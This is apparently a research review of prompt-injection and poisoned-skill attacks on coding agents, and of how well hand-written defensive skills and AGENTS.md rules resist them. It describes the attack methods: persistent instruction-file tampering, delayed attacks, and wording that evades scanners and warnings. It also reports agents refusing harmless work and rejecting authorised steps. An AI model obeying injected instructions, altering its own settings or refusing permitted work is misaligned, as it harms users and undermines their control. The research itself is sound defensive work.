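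Splitting an attack across sessions also makes it harder to recognise. In SkillHarm, Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of the immediate attacks but only 2.1% of the delayed ones, and Kimi K2.6 refused 20.0% of the immediate attacks and none of the delayed ones. In a delayed attack, the first session makes a small change to a skill but does no harm, and by the second session the changed skill looks like any other.

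AutoRedClaw measures the two steps separately. One set of cases tests whether outside content can get the agent to alter its instruction file or install a malicious skill. The other set starts with the altered file or malicious skill already in place and tests whether the agent then does harm. Each rate below comes from 30 cases.

| Test | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
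| Ordinary injection, harm in the same session | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Agent alters its instruction file | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Agent installs a malicious skill | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Altered instruction file leads to harm | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Installed malicious skill leads to harm | 66.7% | 30.0% |

Persistent files are clearly more dangerous than ordinary injections for Codex, but the evidence for Claude Code is weak. There, an altered instruction file led to harm in four cases out of 30, and ordinary injections in five. Only installed skills led to harm noticeably more often, and with so few cases even that difference could be chance.

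A full attack needs both steps to succeed. Multiplying the two rates for the instruction file gives about 49% for Codex and 6% for Claude Code. These are only rough estimates because the two steps were tested on different cases. They also leave out the extra chance that the altered file gives the attacker in each new session, which is what makes persistence valuable.

The harness seems to account for much of the difference. In OpenClaw, the same Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 86.7% of the cases with an altered AGENTS.md and 70.0% of those with an altered memory file. Claude Code's rate was 13.3%, partly because it did less overall. It completed the user's own task in only 36.7% of its instruction-file cases, compared with 83.3% for OpenClaw. Li and colleagues selected attacks that had worked in a trial on OpenClaw, so their rates are higher than they would be for unselected attacks.

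### A planted AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, reported an attack of this kind in real use. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file on one customer's machine, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. The file led a coding agent to try to install a malicious software package, but Forever's software blocked the installation.

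Nobody knew how the file got there. The company suspects a website put it there, because websites can save files to the Downloads folder without a click or permission. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but this protection doesn't cover text files.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, opened Codex in a folder with the attacker's file and gave it an unrelated task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the package named in the file. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opens a calculator. Because Codex uses those settings everywhere on the machine, the attacker's command also runs in later sessions on unrelated projects, and it would keep running even if the user deleted the file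 from Downloads.

The attacker's file was aimed at Codex, so Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md, the equivalent for Claude Code. It contained an instruction to send the agent's traffic through a server they controlled, which would give them the user's login token. Claude Code did so about 50% of the time. The 90% and 50% rates aren't a fair comparison of the two products, since they come from different attacks with different goals, but the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

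Starting an agent in the Downloads folder is apparently common. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, half of Forever's customers do it at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times, though companies that pay for agent monitoring probably use agents more than most people do. The evidence of a real attack so far comes from a single machine and was reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks.

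Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to fix, because the agents follow instruction files as intended. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* relays Forever's advice to keep agents out of the Downloads folder and to look for instruction files the user didn't write, both there and in copied code repositories. Users should also check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers and leave approval requests and sandboxes on.

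### Can a scanner find a harmful skill?

Several companies offer scanners that check a skill before the user installs it. Ning and colleagues tested two of them on SkillHarm, one of which can run on different language models.

| Scanner | Immediate attacks detected | Delayed attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 68.8% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 5.2% |
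| Snyk's Agent Scan | 7.4% | 9.9% |

The best combination missed 44% of the immediate attacks. Changing the model behind the same scanner cut its detection rate for delayed attacks from 68.8% to 5.2%. SkillHarm's attacks are harder to detect than careless ones because the agent that designed them could check its drafts with another detector.

False alarms also limit scanners. In the README tests, rule-based scanners frequently flagged legitimate files because legitimate documentation is full of commands and file paths. Skills contain the same material. A warning is a good reason to read the skill closely, but a clean result is weak evidence that the skill is safe.

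### Defending through the same channel

A defensive skill and a poisoned one both reach the model as text in a skills folder, with no reliable mark of which one the user wrote. If the user's skill has a rule never to send files to outside addresses and a downloaded skill has an instruction to back up every invoice to an outside server, the model must decide which instruction applies.

Ning and colleagues tested a general warning that told agents that attackers may put harmful instructions in skills, and that they should read skills carefully, keep to the user's task and disregard anything malicious or conflicting. For Codex and OpenCode, they put the warning in AGENTS.md, where a user would. The attack success rate fell for some agents but stayed above 70% for nearly all of them. The test used only the attacks that had worked best without a warning, so it doesn't show how much a warning helps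 against an average attack. The result makes sense, because a harmful step that fits the skill's procedure doesn't appear to conflict with the task, and the warning doesn't help against a script the agent hasn't read.

The attacker may also be able to change the user's rules. In AutoRedClaw, outside content got Codex to add a malicious instruction to AGENTS.md, the file where a Codex user would write defensive rules, in 76.7% of cases. Unless code prevents the agent from writing to this trusted file, it can contain the attacker's rules alongside the user's.

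## What does a hand-written defensive skill do inside the agent?

A defensive skill adds text to the agent's context. It blocks nothing by itself, and any scripts that come with it work only if the agent runs them. How much it helps depends on whether the text reaches the context in time and whether the model follows it.

### How a skill loads

A skill's SKILL.md file opens with a short header containing the skill's name and description. The instructions follow as ordinary text, and the folder can also hold other documents and scripts. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* describes three stages of loading.

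1. When the agent starts, the harness puts each skill's name and description into the system prompt. This takes about 100 tokens per skill.
2. If the user's request matches a description, the model opens SKILL.md with a tool call, and the body enters the context. It normally takes up less than 5,000 tokens.
3. If the body refers to other files, the model can open the documents and run the scripts. Only a script's output enters the context, not its code.

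In the second stage, Claude loads a skill if it judges the skill relevant to the task, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). This suits a skill for filling in PDF forms, because the user asks for that directly. But someone who wants a summary of their email doesn't mention prompt injection, so a defensive skill's description has to say when to load it, such as when reading email.

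In OpenClaw, the model may not see that description. OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that when the list of skills exceeds a size limit, the harness keeps as many names and locations as fit and shortens or drops the descriptions. The model can search for skills missing from the list, but it would have to search for one about injection without being prompted. A user can avoid this by typing a dollar sign and the skill's name in the request, which makes OpenClaw instruct the model to read that skill before acting. The user has to remember to do this for every risky task.

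OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists AGENTS.md among the files that the harness inserts into the system prompt on the first turn of a session, so the model doesn't have to choose to load it. OpenClaw also supplies a default version with a few safety rules, such as not putting secrets in chat and not running destructive commands unless the user asks.

The drawback of AGENTS.md is that its text takes up space in every session, whatever the task. OpenClaw also truncates long files, and Codex by default reads at most 32 kilobytes of project instructions in total. anywhere-agents' *AGENTS.md Reference* reports that one project's file exceeded this limit and lost its safety rules for Git, the program that tracks changes to code.

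### Two public skills and some lines for AGENTS.md

skills.sh's *prompt-defense* (2026) is a skill for email. It directs the agent to scan each email for signs of injection, flag what it finds, and ask the user before doing anything an email requests. The signs come in three levels of severity. The critical ones include orders to ignore earlier instructions and fake system messages. Urgent requests to send a file are rated high, and several commands in a row are rated medium. The agent must never send data to an address that appears only in an email, or forward sensitive content because an email asks for it. It may summarise, list, count and search emails without asking.

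The skill's section on when to activate it is in the body, which the model reads only after opening the skill. This information would have to be in the description to affect whether the model opens the skill.

Open Skill Index's *Prompt Injection Defense* covers outside content in general and includes scripts. One runs a command, such as a web download, and wraps the output in markers that label it as untrusted. Another rates text for injection patterns, from none to high. A third runs the same scan on notes meant for the agent's memory, moves those rated medium or high to a quarantine folder, and saves the rest with a record of their source. The skill also includes rules for the user to copy into AGENTS.md or SOUL.md, another file that OpenClaw loads at the start, so part of the defence doesn't depend on the skill loading.

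The AGENTS.md lines come from an online guide that is also called *Prompt Injection Defense*. They forbid the agent from following instructions found in emails, calendar descriptions or messages. They also require the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before it deletes, archives or forwards emails, changes calendar events, sends messages for the user, creates email filters or shares personal information.

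### Four kinds of written rule

Most of the rules in these texts fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Email skill | General skill | AGENTS.md lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat outside text as data | Never act on an email's instructions without confirmation | Summarise outside content and don't follow it; a script labels it | Never carry out instructions in emails, calendar entries or messages |
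| Look for listed patterns | The model compares the email with a list | A script scores the text | The model ignores attempts to override its instructions |
| Ask before certain actions | Before any action an email requests | Before sending messages | Before the listed actions, such as forwarding mail |
| Protect memory | – | A script scans notes before saving them | – |

**Treating outside text as data** depends on the model's judgement, because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions in a file, as with the to-do list. The ban on following instructions in messages requires even more judgement, because OpenClaw's owner also gives it tasks by message and the model has to work out which messages the rule covers. The general skill's script can label text as untrusted, but OpenClaw already wraps outside content in similar markers, and the model can still obey text inside them.

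Either the model or a script can look for suspicious patterns. The email skill instructs the agent to scan emails before processing them. It describes no script for this, so the model has to scan each email by reading it, which puts any attacker's text in its context. The general skill's script can check a downloaded page before the model reads it, and it always gives the same text the same score.

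Both approaches miss attacks that resemble ordinary work, and both can flag legitimate email. The email skill treats any block of encoded text longer than 50 characters as critical. Attachments are normally encoded this way, so an agent that reads raw messages could flag every attachment.

**Asking before certain actions** requires the model to stop itself, which is easier when the rule names the actions. The AGENTS.md lines require the agent to ask before forwarding any email, so the model only needs to notice that it is about to forward one. The email skill requires the agent to ask when an email requested the action. A model that has mistaken the attacker's request for part of the user's task may not realise that this rule applies.

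The general skill **protects memory** with a script, but the agent can still write to the memory file with its ordinary tools. A false note that matches none of the patterns also goes into memory, although the record of its source may help the user find it later.

The model therefore still decides whether to run a script, but the script's check doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Open Skill Index lists similar limitations alongside the skill and rates restricted permissions, such as read-only access to email, as more reliable than rules in a prompt. *Prompt Injection Defense* also combines its AGENTS.md lines with restrictions on the agent's tools.

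### The inbox with and without the skill

Suppose the user has installed the email skill in OpenClaw and asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The twelfth email again contains a request for last year's tax return.

If the skill loads, the run might go as follows.

1. The model sees the skill's description in the system prompt, decides that it applies, and opens SKILL.md. The rules enter the context.
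2. The model reads the inbox, and the twelve emails enter the context after the rules.
3. The request to send a file to an outside address resembles two of the listed patterns. The model may also connect it with the rule against forwarding sensitive content.
4. The model leaves the tax return alone and writes the summary, with a warning about the twelfth email.

At the last step, the model might instead stop and ask whether to process the email. The skill allows summaries without confirmation, but it also contains a form for asking the user whether to proceed whenever a pattern appears, so the model has to choose. A user who often sees this form because of false alarms may start approving it without reading it.

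If the skill doesn't load, the run is shorter.

1. The model sees a list of skills but opens none, perhaps because the description is missing or a summary seems too simple to need one.
2. It reads the inbox. The context contains the attacker's request but none of the email skill's rules.
3. The model either ignores the request because of its training, or opens the tax return and sends it.

The skill makes no difference in this second run, however good its rules are. In an intermediate case, the model reads the inbox first and opens the skill afterwards. The rules can then help only if the model hasn't already acted on the hostile email.

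### A formula for the remaining risk

The two runs suggest a simple model. Let r be the chance that an attack succeeds without the skill, a the chance that the skill loads, and e the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops when loaded. If the skill loads, the risk is r(1 − e), and if it doesn't, the risk stays at r. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

> Remaining risk = a · r(1 − e) + (1 − a) · r = r(1 − ae)

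With the invented values r = 40%, a = 0.5 and e = 0.6, the remaining risk is 40% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or 28%. The skill stops 60% of the attacks when it loads, but it loads only half the time, so it reduces the total risk by 30%.

With the same r and a, perfect rules would still leave a risk of 20%, because the skill is absent from half the runs. Loading the original rules every time would reduce the risk to 16%, so in this example a user would gain more from making sure the rules load than from perfecting them.

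Moving the rules to AGENTS.md raises *a* to nearly 1. The rules may stop a smaller share of attacks there, for example because a long session separates them from the email, but they would still do better than the skill if they stopped more than 30%. The benefit also depends on the model. If *r* is 1%, the same skill reduces the risk to 0.7%, which may not be worth many false alarms.

The formula assumes the skill is equally likely to load whether or not the task is risky. But a defensive skill is more likely to load when the user mentions email than when the agent comes across a hostile file during other work. Suppose the risk is 20% in the half of tasks where the skill loads and 60% in the other half. The average is still 40%, but the remaining risk is 34% rather than 28%.

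The formula also leaves out lost utility, and it assumes that the rules never make an attack more likely to succeed.

### What the user gains from writing the rules

A user can put facts in a skill that the model's developer can't know. In the inbox example, the user knows who prepares their tax return, and could write that tax documents go only to that accountant, at a specified address, and only when the user asks in the chat. The model could then compare the email with a specific fact, which neither of the public skills provides.

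Anyone can also open SKILL.md and read the agent's defensive rules, which is impossible with the weights of a trained model. A skill needs no extra service or subscription, although users of a paid model will be charged for the tokens the skill adds.

The same text can also be used with different models and harnesses. Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and skills.sh lists installations of the email skill in OpenClaw, Codex, Claude Code and two other agents. Models may still differ greatly in how reliably they follow the same rules.

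### Why the rules may fail

Even after the rules load, they compete with the user's request, other skills and the attacker's email. More forceful wording may not solve this. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* recommends leaving more to Claude's judgement, because the strict rules in earlier prompts didn't suit every case. Its example is a rule about code comments, so the advice may not carry over to security. But a ban on forwarding sensitive mail would also need exceptions, such as when the user asks the agent to send a document to their accountant.

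The agent may also change the rules. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes a feature that lets the agent write and revise its own skills. By default the changes take effect immediately, but OpenClaw saves the previous version so that the user can undo them. The feature doesn't manage skills that users write themselves, but those skills are files, and the agent can edit files directly unless the user restricts its tools. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Defense* recommends denying the agent its writing and editing tools.

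If a user asks the agent to write the defensive skill, OpenClaw treats it as one of the agent's own skills, which it archives by default after 30 days without use. A defensive skill that rarely loads could therefore disappear from the list. OpenClaw may also move parts of a long skill into separate files, which the model has to open before it can follow the instructions in them. A second model call checks that the move hasn't weakened any rules.

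Many users will download a defensive skill from a stranger, and a malicious skill can be disguised as a defence. Anthropic advises people to use only skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, and to treat installing a skill like installing software.

A defensive skill can look suspicious even if it isn't malicious. In ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), an automated review rated ClawGuard-Shield, a skill on OpenClaw's public registry that detects prompt injection, as suspicious with medium confidence. The skill's code needed a rules file that wasn't in the package, and it could read and rewrite configuration files that its listing didn't mention. These faults don't show that the skill is malicious, but they are good reasons to inspect it before using it. The scan also flagged attack phrases in the skill's text, which the review accepted as normal for a tool that detects them.

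### A guide for non-technical users

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) is a guide for people who lack the technical knowledge to check a skill's code or restrict an agent's tools. It describes seven risks in plain language, including prompt injection, malicious plugins, leaked passwords and runaway costs, and gives practical steps for each. Its companion skill automates some of the security settings, unlike a skill that only adds warnings to the context.

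The guide recommends turning on a sandbox or browser isolation to defend against prompt injection, if the installed version of OpenClaw supports it. Users should also distrust any action the agent proposes just after reading a web page or message, unless they explicitly asked for it. If they can't confirm that they authorised a sensitive action, such as sending private files or transferring money, they should reject it and start a new conversation.

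This is the same idea as asking before certain actions, but it relies on the user to notice the problem. It is sensible advice for an agent that asks first, but in the inbox example the agent may send the tax return without asking, leaving the user nothing to reject. Elsewhere, the guide addresses this by recommending that users set OpenClaw to require confirmation before high-risk operations. A sandbox might not protect the tax return, because it limits where commands run and what they can reach, and an agent with access to the file and the mailbox could still send it.

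Zheng and colleagues report no tests of the guide or the skill. They don't compare attack success rates with and without the skill, or check whether non-technical users can follow the steps. They leave it to future research to study how many people adopt the advice and how well it works.

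## How much do hand-written skills reduce successful attacks?

Zheng and colleagues didn't test their guide, but four other groups measured written defences in 2026. The results range from almost no effect to a drop in the attack success rate from 67% to 10%. Much of that variation comes from how the text reached the model and how much its writer knew about the attack.

Three of the four studies test attacks that arrive through skills and the files around them, which models resist less well than ordinary injections. The fourth tests harmful coding requests. None covers the exact case in the inbox example, where a user's own skill is meant to protect against a hostile email.

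### A safety skill and an AGENTS.md file in Codex

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to what a user might do. It contains 155 attacks built around 47 ordinary tasks from an existing benchmark. The user's request is always harmless. The attack is in a skill, usually together with other files the agent uses for the task, such as a helper script, a memory file or reference documents. The attacks fall into six areas, including misleading reference material, fake approvals, and changes that persist into later sessions. After each run, a program written for that case checks for concrete evidence of harm, such as leaked text or a poisoned memory record.

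Jin and colleagues tested a written defence on 60 of the cases, ten from each area. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4, then added two trusted files, a safety skill and an AGENTS.md.

| | No defence | With both files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | 18 of 60 (30.0%) |
| User tasks fully completed | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |

Successful attacks fell by 28% and completed tasks by 25%. An agent that did about a quarter less of everything would produce nearly the same numbers, so this result doesn't show that the agent got better at telling the attacker's instructions from the user's. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the skill, which the model has to open, from that of AGENTS.md, which Codex loads at the start.

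The skill covers six threats: prompt injection, data theft, attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, malicious packages, unauthorised code and social engineering. It also gives the agent eight questions to answer before any high-risk action. The list of threats omits poisoned skills, although the benchmark consists of them. One rule ranks skill instructions above the user's request to keep users from overriding the safety rules, but this also favours an attacker who has written a skill. The AGENTS.md file classes everything the user types as untrusted, along with files from the internet. A better text might therefore have stopped more attacks or led to fewer failed tasks.

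Both files instruct the agent to get the user's approval for risky steps. An automated test normally has nobody to answer, so the agent might have completed some of the lost tasks with a short reply from a real user.

Some of these attacks are also hard to stop with any written rule because, as with SkillHarm's scripts, the agent may never read the harmful step. In 20 of the 60 cases, the attack depends on a supporting file, such as a modified program that the agent runs or a memory carried over from an earlier step. Across three undefended runs, these cases produced an average of 11.3 of the 26.3 successful attacks per run. When Jin and colleagues removed the supporting files, only one of the 20 attacks still worked.

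### How certain is the drop from 25 to 18?

The drop is 7 cases in 60, or 11.7 percentage points. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

> SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60] = √[0.417 × 0.583/60 + 0.300 × 0.700/60] ≈ 0.087

where p₁ and p₂ are the attack success rates without and with the two files. The 95% interval is 11.7 ± 1.96 × 8.7 points, or roughly −5 to +29. The result is therefore compatible with a defence that stops more than two-thirds of the successful attacks, and also with one that lets a few more through.

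Jin and colleagues also ran the undefended agent three times on the same 60 cases. It failed in 25, 25 and 29 of them, a standard deviation of 2.3 cases. A drop of seven cases looks large compared with that variation.

The standard deviation measures how much the count changes through chance variation in the agent's behaviour on the same cases, so it helps show whether the files made a difference in these 60 cases. The interval also accounts for the choice of cases, since another 60 attacks might have been easier or harder to stop. It is therefore the better guide to how much the files would help against other attacks of this kind.

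Even on the same 60 cases, the drop of seven successful attacks is weaker evidence than it first looks, because the defended agent was run only once. The standard deviation is about 2.3 cases for a single run, but about 2.3 × √2, or 3.3, for the difference between two single runs, so the drop is about twice the typical variation. The 2.3 is itself a rough estimate, based on only three runs. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues report 23 successful attacks for what appears to be the same undefended set-up, which would reduce the drop to five.

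Successful attacks totalled 25 in both undefended runs, but the counts within individual areas changed more. In one of the six areas, which covers corrupted output and leaked data, successful attacks rose from two in ten in the first run to six in ten in the second. In another area, they fell from four to one.

On the other hand, the independence assumption may understate the evidence for the files. Both versions of the agent faced the same 60 cases, so the appropriate test compares them case by case. The totals of 25 and 18 could mean that the files stopped seven attacks and let no new ones through, a split so uneven that it would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. They could also mean that the files stopped 12 attacks and let five new ones through, in which case the figure would be 14%.

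The loss of five completed tasks is just as uncertain. Its 95% interval, calculated the same way as for the attacks, runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 8.

### A skill that is available and a skill that is loaded

A defensive skill can't help if the agent never opens it. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The study selected 263 skills that put users at risk from about 176,000 collected from two public marketplaces. Of these, 139 hide a plainly malicious step behind a useful purpose. The other 124 do something the user hasn't authorised but that could be fine with permission, such as collecting sensitive data for a task.

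Each skill comes with a harmless task in an isolated environment. An attack counts as successful if the agent attempts the dangerous action, even when the environment blocks it. A language model judged the runs, and each model attempted each task once.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a guard skill using their own list of attack types. In one condition, the guard was in the skills folder and the agent could choose to open it. In the other, the agent loaded it before using the risky skill. They also gave each agent 40 harmless skills with matching tasks, to see how often the guard led the agent to block or refuse legitimate work.

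| Model | ASR, no guard | ASR, guard available | ASR, guard loaded | Harmless tasks refused, guard available | Harmless tasks refused, guard loaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 43.0% | 22.4% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3% | 29.7% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

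Making the guard available lowered the attack success rate by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and loading it lowered the rate by an average of 15.9. With 263 single runs per condition, chance could explain any one of the four small reductions from making the guard available, though the rate fell in all four cases. The reductions from loading it are too large for chance to explain.

Liu and colleagues say the gap arises because the agent has to suspect a risk before it consults the guard, and the risky skills look useful. Under the earlier formula, r(1 − ae), the averages would fit a guard that loaded in about a fifth of the runs where it could have helped. This is only an inference, because it assumes the guard works equally well in both conditions once loaded.

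For Haiku 4.5, the loaded guard removed nearly all of the risk added by the risky skills. When Liu and colleagues gave Haiku the same tasks without those skills, it still took the dangerous action in about 6% of runs, for example by reading sensitive files it didn't need. With the risky skill and the loaded guard, the rate was 7.2%. The other two models in this comparison stayed further above their rates without the risky skills, which were about 9% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash.

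These numbers probably overstate what an ordinary user's skill would achieve, because the guard's text drew on the same categories as the attacks. But they may understate it in another respect, because every run, including those without a guard, had a system prompt that told the agent to put the user's goal first and not to treat skills as trusted authorities. The results therefore measure what a longer written defence added to a short one.

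The results support the earlier suggestions to name the skill in each risky request or move its text to AGENTS.md. For Gemini 3 Flash, the skill stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when its text was loaded, but almost none when it was only available.

### Warnings that name the forbidden action

A written rule can also be much more specific than a general guard. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested rules about the specific action the attacker wanted. Its dataset, which ClawGuard's developers also used, has 202 pairs across 23 skills, each combining an injection with a user task. In 76 pairs the injected instruction is plainly harmful, such as an instruction to delete the user's files. In the other 126 it could be legitimate in some settings, such as an instruction to upload a backup of each finished document to a central server.

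Schmotz and colleagues wrote two policies for every injection of the second kind, one warning that the action breaks the rules and one permitting it. In the backup example, the warning states that transfers to unapproved destinations violate the data-handling policy and must go to the security officer. The permission names the server and approves the backups. They put the policy in the system prompt, or in AGENTS.md when they tested Codex. A language model then checked the record of commands and the resulting files to see whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction.

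The table shows how often each model did so. Under the permitting policy, carrying out the instruction is the correct response.

| Model | No policy | Warning | Permission | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 96.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 77.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
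| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
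| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% | 70.7% | 79.2% |

Across the 11 models, the warning lowered the mean attack success rate from 42.5% to 30.3%, and the mean share of completed tasks rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. Successful injections fell by about three-quarters for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for most of the Gemini models.

In the paper's full results, the warning cut the attack success rate by about a quarter for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (17 points) and Sonnet 4.5 (8 points). The paper's text, however, says the warning helped Sonnet but barely affected Codex-Max. The text also gives Haiku 4.5's rate without a policy as 41.0%, while the full results give 8.6%, so the text and the full results may come from different versions of the experiment.

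Whoever wrote these warnings already knew the attack, an advantage users seldom have when writing their own rules. A user would have to anticipate, for example, that a skill for making slides might upload the slides to a server. A broad rule against sending files to unapproved addresses would cover that case, but not an injection that alters a document's contents.

An attacker can also weaken the warning by adding one sentence to the skill's description, which is in the system prompt along with the warning. When Schmotz and colleagues tested this on three models, the mean attack success rate under the warning rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, close to the 46.8% measured with neither the warning nor the extra sentence.

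### General and specific skills within the same length

How specific the rules should be depends partly on space. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with skills that a language model wrote. In one method, the model turned known attacks into detection rules. In the other, it reviewed cases where an undefended agent had done harm and identified what should have alerted the agent. Each skill could have at most 10,000 characters, about 2,400 tokens. Wu and colleagues put its full text in the system prompt from the start because they feared that a malicious first request might persuade the agent not to open it.

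Wu and colleagues used RedCode, which tests whether a coding agent will carry out harmful commands or write malware. It doesn't measure prompt injection or separate the user's requests from instructions in a file, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about injection through files. Their results are evidence on whether a written policy can change what an agent does, but they don't show how well it would protect an inbox.

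RedCode has 27 classes of harmful command. Wu and colleagues used half of its cases to write the skills and the other half to test them on six models. Each skill covered all 27 classes, a group of six to eight related classes, or one class. For comparison, they also tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model that screens each request. The rates below are for skills written from the agent's failures.

| Defence | Mean ASR for harmful commands |
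| --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% |
| One skill for all classes | 40.1% |
| One skill for each group of classes | 35.4% |
| One skill for each class | 10.1% |

The 10.1% figure applies only if the operator knows the class of attack in advance. Wu and colleagues tested each of these skills only on the class it was written for, and nothing in the system chose the right skill for a new request. This setup might suit a service with one narrow function. An assistant that reads mail, browses and runs commands could meet any class of attack, so 40.1% is the relevant figure for it.

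One model considerably lowers that 40.1% average. With the general skill, attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time against OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and an average of 46.7% of the time against the other five models. The second figure is higher than Llama Guard's average across all six. GPT-oss-120B refused 0.1% of the requests, and in most cases it tried to do the harmful task and failed. The skill may also have made this model worse at legitimate work, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

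The group skills also helped somewhat against attacks outside their own group. On DeepSeek V3.2, 79.0% of attacks succeeded with no defence. With the group skills, 39.6% succeeded within the skill's own group and 53.0% outside it. The rate with the general skill was about the same as the latter, at 52.7%. Rewording harmful requests as role-play or hypothetical scenarios raised the mean attack success rate with the general skill to 47.8%, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard.

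Two further experiments are useful to people who write their own rules. In the first, Wu and colleagues replaced each merged group skill with its single-class skills, joined together and cut to the same length as the merged skill. The mean attack success rate fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. Merging the rules had removed concrete checks for particular tools, file paths and sequences of actions. In the second, they varied the length of the single-class skills on DeepSeek V3.2. At 2,000 characters, the skills held mostly general safety advice and worked poorly against harmful commands. Longer skills worked better, but the improvement levelled off at about 6,000 characters.

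A list of concrete checks therefore seems to work better than general advice of the same length. The advantage shrinks when attackers change their wording. The pasted rules beat the merged ones on five of the six models for plain requests, but on only three for reworded requests.

### Refused tasks and ignored permissions

The amount of harmless work blocked also varies greatly between models. With the guard loaded in Liu and colleagues' test, Haiku 4.5 refused or blocked 24 of the 40 harmless tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro seven, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini three and Gemini 3 Flash two. Gemini had the best trade-off, since the guard also roughly halved its attack success rate. Haiku had the lowest attack success rate of the four, but few people would keep an assistant that fails to do three in five harmless tasks.

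Wu and colleagues report much less disruption to ordinary work. When they gave the models 731 descriptions of ordinary programming tasks, the skills written from known attacks led to refusals in about 0.1% of cases. The skills written from agents' failures were less predictable. One of them made Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks, probably because broad descriptions of harmful intent also fit some legitimate work. The test is lenient, because each model gave only one reply and never had to do the task. It would miss an agent that accepts the job and then stops halfway to ask about a routine command.

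Written permissions can also fail. Opus 4.5 carried out the doubtful action in 26.6% of cases without a policy, but in 1.4% when the policy explicitly allowed it. In one run it completed the user's task, skipped the authorised step and described the policy as malicious content made to look official. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that vouching for the action made the model more suspicious. None of the several other policy framings they tried reliably solved the problem.

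The Gemini models were more likely to act when a policy gave permission, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were less likely to. This matters for rules with exceptions, such as one that lets tax documents go to a named accountant. But the permissions in this test were unusual because they came under a capitalised heading about a system administrator's security protocol and approved a step the user hadn't mentioned. A plain note about an accountant, backed by a request in the chat, might not make Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely to act.

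### Comparing the skill with a change of model or harness

Besides writing rules, a user can switch models or run the same model in another harness. Jin and colleagues' main experiment, which used all 155 attacks and no added defence, gives an idea of how much each switch matters.

| Harness | Model | ASR | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
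| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

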